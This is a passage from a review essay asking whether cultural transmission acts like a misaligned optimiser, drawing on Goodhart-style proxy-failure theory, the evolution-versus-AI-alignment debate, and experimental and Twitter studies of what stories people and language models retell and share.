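The same thing could happen among newspapers. Ten editors might all prefer sober headlines, but once one of them starts exaggerating and takes the others' readers, the rest have to lower their standards or risk losing their jobs. This gives the fourth premise some support because it explains why people who notice a harm may fail to remove it.

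Alexander also lists things that hold the process back: spare resources, physical limits, coordination, and the fact that competitors often have to please customers. The last matters for culture because some readers will pay for accuracy. Most people who pass on stories also aren't competing for a living, so a grandmother who tells a duller but truer version of a family story loses no income. The Moloch argument therefore fits professional producers of culture much better than ordinary hosts.

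### The memetic objective

Farlow and colleagues added their "memetic objective", the replication of ideas, to two terms from machine learning. The base objective is what a training process selects for, and a mesa objective is what the trained system itself optimises for. For humans, they took genetic replication as the base objective and people's survival and desires as the mesa objective.

Farlow and colleagues argue that a religion is more likely to spread if it gives people company and makes them more altruistic. Rules for marriage and against contraception would once have increased the number of children, so the religion and its members' genes spread together. They say that 47 per cent of Americans now identify as religious, down from 73 per cent in 1937. Those percentages match Gallup's figures for membership of a church, synagogue or mosque, which is not quite the same as identifying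 as religious. They ask whether non-religion conflicts with the base objective, and answer "Maybe." They suspect that AI systems which share data and imitate one another could develop a memetic objective too, and that it might become obvious only after testing.

The argument uses "objective" in two senses. A mesa objective is something that a system searches for, as people do when they plan how to find a partner. Religions don't plan. If "this religion has the objective of spreading" means only that the religions around today are the ones that spread, it adds nothing to the account of selection. The proposal is still a useful reminder that two selection processes act on the same people at different speeds. But determining whether they conflict in a given case requires counting children and converts, whether or not a third objective is posited.

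### Whether selection can fail at anything

One could reject the whole argument by arguing that selection has no goal. If nobody meant copying to measure anything, it can't be a bad measure, and calling some part of culture "misaligned" only expresses the speaker's dislike of it.

John and colleagues faced a similar objection about peacocks. They had treated the peacock's tail as a possible proxy failure. Peahens judge a mate's quality by his tail, and tails may have grown until they no longer indicated quality. In a published commentary, Nonacs replied that nothing has failed, because a peahen's true goal is to have offspring that reproduce, and if other peahens like long tails, a long-tailed father will give her attractive sons. Biologists call this runaway selection. Another commentator, Pernu, pointed out that even drug addiction is a success for the brain's dopamine system.

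John and colleagues accept both points. They hold that there is no single correct goal, and that every claim of failure depends on whose goal one has in mind. But they think such claims are still informative. They ask readers to imagine a second population of peafowl on a nearby island, where a predator catches any peacock with an above-average tail. Runaway selection never starts in that population, which wastes less energy on display and is fitter on average. On the first island, each peahen chooses well given what the others choose, yet the population is worse off.

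This reply also works for culture, and it fits Kulveit and colleagues' definition of alignment as how well a system satisfies what humans want. People can judge whether a river serves their town well without supposing that the river is trying to. Pernu suggested judging success from the perspective of the larger system that contains the others. John and colleagues disagree with that as a general rule, because when a company profits from its customers' addiction, the customers' goals should count for more than the market's, even though the market is the larger system.

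The reply does have a drawback. Nobody chose copying because it seemed to track a target, so there is no reason to assume that popular ideas were once good and have got worse. John and colleagues' response to their commentators distinguishes closed proxy failure, in which optimisation makes a proxy worse, from open proxy failure, in which the proxy was poor for some other reason. They consider the distinction essential because relying more on the proxy may help in open failure but tends to make closed failure worse. If catchy tunes were never any better than dull ones, a world full of catchy tunes is not an example of Goodhart's law.

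The cues that hosts use to decide what to copy are a more convincing proxy. People can't test most of what they hear, so they copy what is common or what successful people do. Jansson describes such conformity and prestige biases as part of the "standard model" of cultural evolution. A learner who uses them does have a goal, and relies on an imperfect sign of it. Other people can fake the sign, for instance by buying followers or renting a sports car. The strong form is therefore easier to defend if it starts from learners' cues rather than from selection in general.

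### Reconstruction and invention

The anthropologist Dan Sperber's theory of cultural attraction challenges the first premise, that copying preserves enough for differences to add up. If people rebuild a ghost story as they retell it, and every version returns to a lady in white on a staircase within three tellings, an improved version gains no lasting advantage because the improvement is gone by the fourth.

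But if reconstruction tends towards more than one form, selection can choose between them. Joseph Henrich and Robert Boyd showed this mathematically in *On Modeling Cognition and Culture* (2002). When people rebuild everything they hear into one of a few stable forms, the population behaves as though it contained a few faithfully copied variants, and even a weak preference can determine which one spreads. If half the tellings end up with the lady in white and half with a headless horseman, the scarier figure may take over.

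Attraction can also harm hosts without selection, as the transmission term of the Price equation allows, for instance if listeners tend to remember a vague accusation as a definite one. "Optimiser" would then be the wrong word, because nothing would be selecting for ever more contagious variants. The population would only be settling into the forms that human memory tends to produce, so there is no particular reason to expect it to keep getting worse.

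Jansson describes a further process, in which cultural traits keep one another from changing. The save icon is still a floppy disk, neighbouring countries have railways of different gauges, and the Mars Climate Orbiter crashed in 1999 after one team used metric units and another apparently used US customary ones. People keep such standards because so much else depends on them that switching is difficult. Their persistence could be mistaken for selection for the wrong thing, but enough coordination can overcome it. Until 1967, Swedes drove on the left in cars with the steering wheel also on the left, which made overtaking dangerous. That year the whole country switched to driving on the right.

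Sweden's switch was deliberate, and deliberate change is another reason to doubt the comparison with genes. Mutations are blind, whereas songwriters, priests and advertisers design what they circulate. This makes culture less like biology but more like machine training, which usually calculates the adjustments that will raise the reward instead of trying random ones. Whether design protects the hosts depends on what the designer wants. A doctor writing a leaflet on vaccination and a swindler selling a fake cure may both study what people remember, and the swindler will find a shortcut far sooner than blind variation would.

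### Culture that keeps its hosts alive

In *The Secret of Our Success* (2016), Henrich describes how the Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon prepare bitter manioc, a root that contains dangerous amounts of cyanide. They scrape, grate and wash it, boil the liquid, and leave the fibre and starch for two days before baking them. Just boiling the root would be much less work and remove the bitter taste, but it would leave enough cyanide to cause serious illness over many years. Hardly anyone could learn the reason for the extra steps from personal experience. The Portuguese took manioc to Africa without this technique, and chronic cyanide poisoning is still a problem in parts of the continent.

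Henrich, like Boyd and Peter Richerson in *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985), uses knowledge of this sort to explain how people came to live almost everywhere on Earth. Culture can also be expected to be useful on the whole, since a capacity to learn from others would hardly have evolved if it had mostly taught people harmful nonsense. The manioc case is especially awkward for the strong form. People use bitterness as a proxy for poison, but boiling manioc removes the bitterness without removing enough of the poison. An intelligent individual relying on that proxy would have been poisoned, while a tradition that nobody fully understood avoided the mistake.

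Boyd and Richerson think that the rules of thumb that let people learn from others with little effort also lead them to adopt some harmful cultural variants. On the Pacific island of Pohnpei, men won prestige by bringing large yams to feasts, and farmers ended up growing yams that took several men to carry. Boyd and Richerson compare this to the peacock's tail, because admiration for huge yams could spread along with the skill of growing them, well past the point where size was good evidence of a good farmer. In a milder version of Dawkins's example of the celibate priest, they also argue that people with few children have more time to become teachers or managers, whom others imitate, so a preference for small families can spread even though people who hold it leave fewer descendants.

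In this literature, though, "adaptive" means good for genetic fitness. Preparing manioc properly improves both people's genetic fitness and their wellbeing. Small families can be maladaptive, yet many parents are very happy with theirs. A warrior code might help a tribe take its neighbours' land while making life miserable for most of its own young men. So the evidence that culture is mostly adaptive doesn't show that it is mostly good for its hosts, and only some of the maladaptive cases show that it harms them.

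A more direct test of the fourth premise is to ask what removes harmful variants. Communities that skip steps in preparing manioc fall ill, much as a badly run company loses money. This correction works well when the harm falls quickly on the people who adopted the variant, and poorly when it takes decades or falls on someone else. It also works better when neighbouring communities do things differently. *Dynamic diversity is the answer to proxy failure* (2024), another commentary on John and colleagues, argues that a diverse and changing pool of agents makes proxy failure less severe. Villages with different remedies for fever can compare them and discover that some don't work. A worldwide audience with a single remedy can't make that comparison, though it would also hear of a good remedy much sooner.

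Hosts also learn, so readers who are always disappointed by a certain style of headline stop clicking on it, and writers have to invent another. John and colleagues call this kind of arms race a proxy treadmill. It produces constant change and growing elaboration, but no steady decline. However, Jansson notes that people may acquire many of their learning strategies from others rather than from their genes. In that case culture shapes how people filter ideas as well as the ideas themselves, and a community could lose the habit of checking sources in the same way that it loses a craft.

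### Disagreement about the good

A devout believer sees the decline of religion as a disaster, while many atheists see it as progress. If people can't agree on what culture should aim for, claiming that it has missed its target may amount to taking sides. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* partly answers this problem by working out how much agreement a claim of proxy failure needs.

Neth starts from a 2020 model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. In the model, a state of the world is a list of features, such as the amounts of happiness and beauty. Every feature requires resources, which are limited, and each has a minimum level. The proxy includes some features and omits the rest. When the proxy reaches its maximum, every omitted feature must be at its minimum. If one were higher, an optimiser could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to increase an included feature, and raise the proxy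 further.

That is harmful only if the ignored features are worth something. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell supplied a condition meant to guarantee harm, but Neth shows that it doesn't, because a high enough floor can prevent the damage. It also rules out any value function with a limit to how bad things can get. Neth prefers a condition called Actual Balance. Some ignored feature $k$ is currently above its floor $b_k$, and any attainable state that has it at the floor is worse than the present state $s_0$:

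$$u(s_0) > u(s) \quad \text{for every attainable } s \text{ with } s_k = b_k$$

Here $u$ is true value. If Actual Balance holds, then maximising the proxy eventually leaves things worse than they are now.

Crude optimisation can be an improvement if things are bad enough to begin with. In Neth's example, value is the sum of happiness $x$ and beauty $y$, which can't be negative and must satisfy $2^x + 2^y \le 20$. An optimiser that counts only happiness ends up with about 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. This reduces the total from 6 to 4.25 if it starts with 3 of each, but raises it slightly, from 4 to 4.25, if it starts with 2 of each.

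People with different values can still agree about the first case. The change gives up 3 units of beauty for 1.25 of happiness, so anyone who gives beauty at least 42 per cent of the weight they give happiness will call it a loss. Actual Balance does not require such weights, only a ranking of states from better to worse, which may leave some pairs unranked. Similarly, people who disagree about God and taxes could agree that a public debate with no accuracy left would be worse than the present one. The objection is therefore much stronger against calling secularisation a failure than against calling a flood of invented murder suspects a failure.

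Neth's result has limits when applied to culture. It describes where optimising a fixed proxy ends up, but not how long this takes, and what people like to copy changes from decade to decade. People also sometimes share things because they are true or beautiful. Copying therefore does not ignore those features entirely, so the proof that ignored features fall to their minimum does not apply.

### Whether humans are misaligned with evolution

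Writers on AI safety often use humans as an example of failed alignment. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that natural selection optimised our ancestors for passing on their genes, but people do not try to do this. The usual example is contraception. Yudkowsky concluded that optimising a system hard for a simple criterion does not make the system care about that criterion.

Jacob Cannell replied in *Evolution Solved Alignment* (2023) that humans are a spectacular success by evolution's standard, since there are about eight billion of them and only a few hundred thousand chimpanzees. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Quintin Pope objected to comparing evolution with AI training. He argued that evolution selected genomes, which set up the brain's learning processes, but could not correct what each person went on to learn, while AI developers train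 a model's behaviour much more directly.

Yudkowsky judges humans by what they are trying to do, while Cannell judges them by how well their genes have done so far, so humans could fail Yudkowsky's test and still pass Cannell's.

If Yudkowsky is right, the products of a selection process can depart from the criterion they were selected for. That is a problem for someone training an AI, but culture is supposed to serve the people it shapes, and if they can defy their genes, they may also be able to refuse to pass on a catchy lie. Contraception is also a poor example of harm, since most people who use it are glad to have it. John and colleagues discuss a similar case, the sweetener aspartame, which triggers taste receptors that evolved to detect energy-rich sugars. It defeats the receptors' original purpose but gives dieters what they want.

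Cannell's view would be mildly reassuring about conflict between culture and genes, because a fast cultural process has run on top of genetic evolution for a long time without ruining it. It is less reassuring for hosts, because if selection reliably produces what it selects for, cultural selection will produce variants that are extremely good at getting copied. Whichever of them is right, the strong form still depends on whether the variants that get copied also tend to be good for people, and the history of human genes can't settle that.

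### When a measure becomes a value

The argument so far has treated what people want as fixed, but the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes in *Value Capture* (2024) how it can change. A person whose values are rich and hard to put into words enters a setting that offers a simplified version, usually a number, and that version comes to dominate their reasoning. For example, someone might buy a step counter to get healthier and end up caring about steps, or join Twitter to talk to people and end up writing for likes. Nguyen worries about bad results, but he also thinks that people need to fit their values to their own lives, and that captured values suit an institution's convenience instead.

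Value capture makes misalignment harder to measure. Suppose users say they want thoughtful posts and a feed gives them furious ones. A survey would reveal the gap. If the same users say five years later that they want furious posts, the gap has closed, but it would be strange to call the feed aligned. But people who take up running to lose weight and come to love it have also changed their values, and nobody considers that a problem. Another commentator, Ainslie, argued that a proxy can become a goal in its own right, and John and colleagues suggest in reply that this may be how humans came to have goals distinct from evolution's. A critic of culture therefore has to distinguish capture from growth, which takes more evidence than a change in someone's values.

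Neth agrees with Nguyen that something goes wrong in value capture but finds it unclear what, since every proxy distorts a value and people often need one to make decisions at all. Neth argues that a captured person maximises the proxy, which under conditions like Actual Balance eventually makes things worse by the person's original values. On this account, a step counter is harmless to someone who only glances at it. This supports Nguyen's conclusion on narrower grounds. If steps tracked health perfectly, Neth's argument would give no reason to object, but Nguyen could still object that the walker had taken their idea of health from a device.

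One remedy Neth considers is to pursue a proxy while checking whether life is getting better, and to stop if it isn't. Neth admits that this can be hard to judge. It is even harder for someone who has come to think that a better life means a higher number. A person can take off the step counter and a company can change its formula, but it is seldom clear who could stop a whole culture from pursuing a proxy.

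### What the analogy needs

An analogy with machine training supports a conclusion about culture only if the conclusion depends on something the two share. Search tends to find shortcuts wherever there is plenty of variation and the feedback favours a proxy, as is the case in parts of culture. But fixing the behaviour by rewriting the reward would require someone to control the reward, as the operator of a ranked feed does, and nobody controls what makes people retell a folk tale.

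The strong form can do without a designer, perfect copying or complete agreement about the good. It can't do without the following, which are matters of evidence and may hold for political rumours while failing for recipes:

- Differences between variants have to survive retelling, or else retelling has to push content in a consistently harmful direction.
- For the kind of content in question, the features that raise copying have to make it worse for its hosts, by a standard that they would accept and that exposure to the content has not simply rewritten.
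- Harmful variants have to spread faster than boredom, ridicule, illness or competition can remove them.
- Changing what gets selected has to change what becomes common. If a platform stops rewarding furious replies and the same posts still win, then its formula was not the main cause.

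## Laboratory studies of copying, retelling and popularity

If most of the popular posts on a platform are angry, the ranking software may have promoted them, or people may like sharing angry posts and would do so without any ranking. Researchers can separate these explanations in a laboratory by removing the ranking, or by keeping it fixed and changing only the content. Separating them matters most for the strong form of the analogy, which does not depend on ranked feeds.

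### Urban legends and disgust

Heath, Bell and Sternberg (2001), in *Emotional Selection in Memes*, asked what makes people pass on urban legends. They focused on disgust, partly because it is hard to see why anyone would want to share it. For their main experiment, they drew 12 legends at random from a collection of 76 and produced three versions of each that differed in how disgusting they were. In the mildest version of a story about a dead rat in a soft drink, a man notices the smell and drinks nothing. In the medium version he drinks the liquid, and in the worst he also swallows pieces of the rat. Each of 42 Duke University students read all 12 stories at one level of disgust and rated, from 1 to 7, how willing they would be to pass them on.

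The most disgusting versions scored 0.71 points higher than the mildest, and did better in 10 of the 12 stories. The medium versions scored only 0.07 points higher than the mildest, which could easily be chance. The students also preferred stories they found plausible, but disgust could outweigh plausibility, since the most disgusting versions were the least plausible and still scored highest.

Heath and colleagues also had 63 students rate 112 legends. More disgusting legends were rated more likely to be passed on, but only after the researchers adjusted for plausibility and similar qualities. Interest and plausibility both had larger effects. The researchers then looked for the 76 disgusting legends on ten websites that collect such stories. Each extra disgusting element, such as contact with a rat or eating something inedible, raised a legend's chance of appearing on one more site by about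 20 per cent. This measures what people did instead of what they said they would do, although the sites may have copied from one another.

All the raters were students at one American university, and *Cross-Cultural Differences in Emotional Selection on Transmission of Information* (2016) reports that the bias varies between cultures. Every legend in the website survey contained something disgusting, so the survey can't show that disgusting legends do better than funny ones.

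The experiments also did not measure harm. Heath and colleagues come closest when they discuss the fear that strangers hide razor blades in Halloween sweets. In a 1985 poll, 60 per cent of parents worried about their children becoming victims. Joel Best, who checked every reported incident since 1958, found a few minor cuts and many hoaxes. Heath and colleagues plausibly suggest that the legend damaged a neighbourhood custom, but this is an illustration rather than an experimental result.

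### Chains of retelling

The Duke students only had to say whether they would pass a story on. In conversation, people also have to remember it and put it into words. Psychologists study this with transmission chains, a laboratory version of the telephone game that dates back to Frederic Bartlett's 1932 work.

*From Storytelling to Facebook* (Acerbi, 2022) used the method with a story about a disease outbreak in a hospital. In the neutral version, the disease spreads when one person touches another. In the disgusting version, the likely source is contaminated faeces in the toilets. The first participant read one version, then rewrote it on a new screen as if retelling it to a friend. The second participant saw only that text and rewrote it for a third. Coders checked each text for about ten pieces of information from the original, such as the name of the hospital and the number of cases.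 Acerbi ran 120 of these three-person chains for each of three kinds of content, half of them with the neutral version, with 1,080 participants in total.

He then asked another 1,200 people whether they would share the original stories, either anonymously on a large network such as Reddit or with friends. The table shows how each kind of content did against its neutral version. (Odds are the chance of sharing divided by the chance of not sharing.)

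| Content | Retelling | Anonymous sharing | Sharing with friends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | More information kept | Odds 1.9 times as high | Odds 1.8 times as high |
| Threatening | More information kept | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Disgusting | No clear difference | Odds 31% lower | No clear difference |

Disgust's failure to show an advantage is surprising given the urban legend results, but it depends on what is counted. When Acerbi looked only at the detail that differed between the two versions, people did remember the disgusting one better, and the advantage for threats disappeared. The differences in retelling were modest, with regression coefficients of 0.126 for negative content and 0.098 for threats. He also used only one story for each kind of content, and the negative story differed from its neutral version more than the others did. The results in the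 table may therefore reflect the three particular stories as much as the three kinds of content. Participants in the second experiment also didn't actually share anything.

*Prestige and content biases together shape the cultural transmission of narratives* did find that negative emotional information had one of the strongest advantages of any content in its stories, while positive emotional information had none. It also found that gossip did no better than ordinary social information. In an earlier experiment that Acerbi cites, social information beat information about survival when people had to recall a story, but not when they chose what to read or what to pass on. Biases in memory may matter much less online, where people can share a story without having to remember it. Acerbi even suggests that online sharing could be less biased by content than oral retelling.

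People may also have social reasons for sharing information. Experiments in *Threat-Related Information Suggests Competence* indicate that people who warn of threats seem more competent. If wanting to seem competent drove sharing, information about threats should have done well among friends in Acerbi's second experiment, but it didn't.

The transmission chains most relevant to the strong form concern bloodletting. Acerbi describes an experiment in which people passed on descriptions of bloodletting more successfully than descriptions of another treatment. Bloodletting harms the people who adopt it, and cases where the more successful variant is harmful are rare in this literature. Most of the experiments show that people readily pass on negative or alarming material. This doesn't show that the material does harm, because a warning about a real danger is also negative.

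### Selection or transformation

Acerbi's two experiments happen to isolate the two terms of the Price equation. When someone shares a post, the copy is perfect, so the transmission term is zero and any change in what circulates comes from selection. In a retelling chain, every version gets exactly one successor, so all versions have the same copying rate. The selection term, a covariance, is therefore zero, and any change must come from how people change the story as they retell it.

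Unlike whole stories, the details within a story compete for room in the reteller's memory. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* treats content biases of this kind as a form of cultural selection. Retellers can also change a story by rewriting it. Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, describe a story, first used with human participants, in which the heroine sees a man taking an old woman's bag. He might be helping her or robbing her. By the end of the chains, people had mostly made him a thief. The original contained neither a kind version nor a nasty one, so the nasty version arose through rewriting, not by outcompeting a kind one.

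Researchers can test for cultural attraction by starting chains from different points and seeing whether they end up in the same place, as some do. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) mentions chains in which colour names converged on patterns found across cultures, and the review of experimental designs describes others in which people gradually made random material more regular. For some material, then, experiments support Sperber's objection that reconstruction can erase the differences on which selection would act. It is harder to say whether this applies to rumours, because a three-person chain is far too short to show where the story would settle.

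### The artificial music market

*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) studied what happens when people can see what is popular, which people in a chain never can. It offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 people, mostly teenagers and young adults from the United States, who could listen to, rate and download them. A fifth of the participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest also saw how many times earlier participants had downloaded each song.

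Salganik and colleagues split this second group into eight separate "worlds", each with its own download counts starting at zero. This let them compare how the same 48 songs did with eight similar audiences. They ran the experiment twice, with about 700 people in each world each time. In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, they appeared in a single column with the most downloaded at the top, a very simple form of engagement-based ranking.

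They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all songs have equal shares of the downloads and close to 1 if one song has nearly all of them. In both experiments, all eight worlds were more unequal than the group that saw no counts. To measure unpredictability, they averaged the difference in each song's market share between pairs of worlds, so a song with 2 per cent of downloads in one world and 6 per cent in another differs by 4 points. Visible counts also increased unpredictability (p < 0.01 in the first experiment and p < 0.001 in the second). Both measures were higher in the second experiment.

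Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its market share among people who saw no download counts. Better songs were more successful on average. The best rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

The first experiment shows that imitation can make hits more extreme without any ranking. The second suggests that ranking by popularity strengthens the effect, but comparing the two experiments is less reliable because the layout changed as well as the order, and differences in recruitment raised the proportion of women from 36 to 74 per cent. The typical participant listened to one song and downloaded none. Salganik and colleagues expect social influence to be much stronger in real markets, which have advertising, critics and media attention.

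A follow-up, *Leading the Herd Astray*, showed some of its 12,207 participants an inverted popularity ranking. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the inversion did not hold for the market as a whole.

### Luck and imitation

A simple model shows how much imitation can amplify luck. Two equally good songs start with one download each, and every new listener picks a song with probability equal to its share of the downloads so far. The first listener is equally likely to choose either song, but if they choose song A, the next listener chooses A with probability 2/3. After 100 listeners, every possible split, from 0–100 to 100–0, is equally likely. About 22 per cent of the time, one song gets at least 90 of the 100 listeners. If each listener chose by tossing a coin instead, this would almost never happen.

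Anyone who saw a 95–5 split would be tempted to explain it by the winner's qualities. The music market had the same problem in a less extreme form, because its songs did differ in quality. Salganik and colleagues suggest that experts fail to predict hits because there is a limit to how predictable hits are, not because the experts are incompetent.

This weakens the picture of culture as an efficient optimiser, because such an optimiser should find roughly the same winners each time it runs. If a market can't reliably pick the most appealing of 48 songs, there is little reason to think that a population reliably picks the most contagious lies. In the terms of the Price equation, early luck changes how often a variant is copied, independently of its value. Selection may still favour certain features on average over thousands of variants, but the success of any one variant is poor evidence of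 that.

Chance can still produce bad outcomes. A false rumour, like a mediocre song, can get a lucky start, and its lead grows once people imitate one another. The music market study also doesn't measure harm, since "quality" there means only what listeners download when they aren't influenced by others.

### Language models as retellers

Acerbi and Stubbersfield replaced the people in transmission chains with the January 2023 version of ChatGPT. They had it summarise stories from five earlier experiments, then summarise its own output two more times. Its retention rate was about 52 percentage points higher for threat-related statements than for other statements. The gap was 32 points for social over non-social information, 12 for negative over positive, and 6 for details that fitted gender stereotypes over those that did not. It also tended to resolve ambiguous details negatively, as people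 had. Because a language model did not evolve to notice threats, Acerbi and Stubbersfield attribute the biases to its training text, which human content biases had already shaped. They ran only five chains per experiment, with one model and one instruction, and most of the change happened in the first summary.

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, ran chains long enough to look for attractors. They used six models, 20 starting texts and three instructions, with five chains of 50 steps for each combination. For properties such as length and toxicity (rude or disrespectful language), they fitted a straight line that predicts the final score from the initial one:

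$$\text{final} = a + s \times \text{initial}$$

Differences between the starting texts are fully preserved if $s$ is 1, while every chain ends at the same score if $s$ is 0. Perez and colleagues therefore define an attractor's strength as $1 - s$ and its position as $a/(1-s)$, the score that a chain would leave unchanged. With $a = 0.2$ and $s = 0.5$, for example, a text that starts at 1 falls to 0.7 after 50 steps and 0.55 after 100, and continues towards 0.4.

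Perez and colleagues used chains in which every step had the same model and the same instruction. Toxicity had the strongest attractors, and fell quickly to almost nothing. Attractors were stronger when instructions were looser, so they were weakest when models rephrased a text and strongest when they continued it. One model looked less toxic than another after a single step but more toxic after nine, so testing only single answers would have given the wrong ranking for the longer chain. Text on the internet seldom passes through the same model and instruction at every step, unlike the text in these chains.

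Later work has extended the method. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) reran a telephone game under three instructions, with 100 chains of 15 steps per instruction, to test how much such results depend on what researchers tell the models. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* mixed people and AI agents in the same chain and varied which part of the work each did.

Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, ran chains of 100 steps with Gemini 3.0 Flash, repeating each chain 100 times. About nine of the 26 details in an invented news article survived, and nearly all the losses came in the first 20 steps. Place names lasted, while quotations and expressions of doubt disappeared almost at once. Ten texts about artificial sweeteners, which ranged from extremely tentative to absolutely certain, all became moderately confident. Their range in confidence shrank from 4.81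 points to 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 10.

The same model rarely preserved disgust. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote five versions of a post about changing jobs, each with a different emotion. Anger was still the main emotion in 94 per cent of the final texts that had started with it, and anxiety in 96 per cent, but disgust in only 4 per cent. When they asked the model to write the message for a human reader, anxiety dropped from 96 to 27 per cent in one step, mostly turning into hope. Unlike some training experiments, this one did not reward the model for its readers' reactions during the chain. Another language model judged the emotions, and there was only one post for each, so the results don't establish a general rule about machine retelling. Still, they are a reason not to assume that models will spread whatever spreads well among people.

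Ghafouri and Ferrara also compared arguments about housing and free speech that appeared alone with arguments that shared a text. When all four arguments on a subject appeared together, models preserved about 25 per cent of the key content of the persuasive arguments and 14 per cent for the weaker ones. When each argument appeared alone, the difference was small or absent. This looks like selection, which appears only when variants compete for space. But the study used only eight arguments, and its test of whether competition reduced preservation more for the weaker ones was inconclusive (p = 0.13).

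In each study, about 200 people then read either an original text or one that had been through the whole chain. Readers found the retold versions more polished and more credible, but remembered fewer of the facts.

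## Observational studies of what spreads online

People in these experiments retold a story at a researcher's request or said whether they would share it. Platform records show what millions of people actually shared, mostly without expecting anyone to study it. The records show which traits are associated with wide sharing, but rarely why.

The number of times people share a post depends on how many of them see it and on what proportion of those pass it on:

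$$\text{shares} = \text{views} \times \text{shares per view}$$

Ranking software and follower counts mainly affect views, while the content of a post mainly affects shares per view. If an angry post gets 10,000 views and 100 shares, and a calm one gets 2,000 views and 80 shares, the angry post has more shares in total but fewer per view (1 per cent against 4 per cent). Most of the studies below had no data on views, so they could not compare shares per view.

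Even shares per view depends partly on who sees a post, as well as on its content. The software may have picked the viewers who were most likely to share, and people tend to follow accounts they agree with. Traits of posts also tend to occur together. If angry posts are mostly about elections, people may be sharing them out of interest in the election rather than because of the anger.

### True and false stories on Twitter

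Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018), in *The spread of true and false news online*, traced about 126,000 Twitter cascades from 2006 to 2017. A cascade is one original tweet together with all its retweets, so a story that ten people tweet independently has ten cascades. They started with stories that six fact-checking organisations had investigated, looked for replies that linked to those organisations' websites, and worked back to the tweets that people were replying to.

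Vosoughi and colleagues found that true stories on Twitter rarely reached more than 1,000 people, whereas the top 1 per cent of false cascades reached between 1,000 and 100,000. True stories also took about six times as long to reach 1,500 people. The people who spread falsehoods had fewer followers and tweeted less, so famous accounts can't explain the difference. After adjustment for such traits, people were an estimated 70 per cent more likely to retweet a falsehood than a truth. Bots sped up both kinds of story about equally.

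Ranking probably isn't the main explanation either. Twitter did not make its ranked feed the default for all users until 2016, near the end of the period, according to *Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics* (DeVerna, Pierri and colleagues, 2024). Vosoughi and colleagues suspected that the explanation was novelty. They compared rumours with the tweets that a sample of users could have seen in the previous 60 days, and false rumours differed more from those tweets than true ones did. Replies to false rumours also expressed more surprise and disgust. Vosoughi and colleagues did not claim that novelty causes retweets.

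They also reported that falsehoods travelled deeper, meaning through longer chains of retweets. The longest false chains had more than 19 steps, while no true one had more than ten. This made it look as though falsehoods had their own way of spreading, from person to person instead of by broadcast.

That part of the result has not held up well. Twitter's data link every retweet to the original tweet, so researchers have to guess who retweeted from whom. DeVerna and colleagues rebuilt more than 40,000 of the same cascades under different assumptions, leaving out about 84,000 that had no retweets. For cascades of roughly 100 people or more, the average overlap between their versions and the original reconstruction was below 0.2, on a scale where 1 means identical. The guesswork affects a cascade's depth but not the number of people in it.

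Juul and Ugander (2021), in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, compared true and false cascades of equal size and found that the differences in shape disappeared, which means false cascades were deeper because they were bigger. Differences in shape between cascades of images, videos, news and petitions remained after the same matching, so the method can detect real differences. True and false stories therefore differ mostly in what Juul and Ugander call infectiousness.

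A small difference in infectiousness can produce a large difference in size. In a simple model, each person who shares a story leads on average to $R$ more people sharing it. If $R$ is below 1, the average cascade contains

$$1 + R + R^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-R}$$

people. Raising $R$ from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles this from 5 to 10.

The true stories in the sample were ones that somebody had found doubtful, because fact-checkers don't investigate routine facts such as football scores. Vosoughi and colleagues tried to address this by having three students check another 13,240 cascades that no fact-checking organisation had covered, and the results were nearly identical. But a rumour-detection program had found those cascades, so they were still not a sample of ordinary true news.

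A single story can also be tweeted independently many times, and true stories were more likely than false ones to have over 1,000 of these separate cascades. An earlier Facebook study of about 4,000 rumours found more shares per true rumour than per false one, though Vosoughi and colleagues considered it inconclusive because it was smaller and predated the rise of false news after 2013. In memetic terms, the variant is the story, and its fitness includes every independent retelling. The Twitter data give good evidence that false tweets tended to spread more than true ones, but much weaker evidence that false stories spread more than true stories.

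### Moral and emotional words

Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017), in *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, studied the wording, rather than the truth, of 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. They used one dictionary to count moral words and another to count emotional words, and classed words in both, such as "hate", as moral-emotional.

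Each additional moral-emotional word was associated with about 20 per cent more retweets, after adjustment for follower numbers and similar factors. By that estimate, a tweet with four such words would get about twice as many retweets as one with none ($1.2^4 \approx 2.07$). Purely moral words made little difference. For gun control and climate change, moral-emotional words were associated with a larger increase in retweets among people on the tweeter's own political side than among opponents.

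The emotions that went with more sharing varied by topic, so a preference for outrage does not fully explain the pattern. In tweets about same-sex marriage, each positive moral-emotional word went with 92 per cent more retweets and each negative one with 13 per cent fewer. In tweets about climate change, only negative words went with more retweets. Disgust had no significant association with sharing for any of the three topics, and sadness consistently went with less sharing.

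Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021), in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, reproduced these results from the original data and then applied the same method to six other sets of tweets. For comparison, they tested a deliberately absurd theory, "XYZ contagion", in which tweets spread because they contain the letters X, Y and Z.

| Subject of tweets | Number of tweets | Change in sharing per moral-emotional word | Change in sharing per X, Y or Z |
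|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | 172,697 | +15% | +8% |
| #MeToo | 151,035 | −9% | +13% |
| Mueller report | 39,068 | +28% | +12% |
| 2016 US election | 8,233 | No clear effect | +1% |
| Brexit result | 5,660 | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Women's March | 3,778 | No clear effect | −11% |

Moral-emotional words were associated with more sharing in two sets, and the letters were in four. When Burton and colleagues added the original study's control variables, the effect for COVID-19 also disappeared. In the three largest sets, they ran dozens of analyses with different controls, and the association for the letters usually stayed positive. These controls included tweet length, which matters because longer tweets contain more of every letter.
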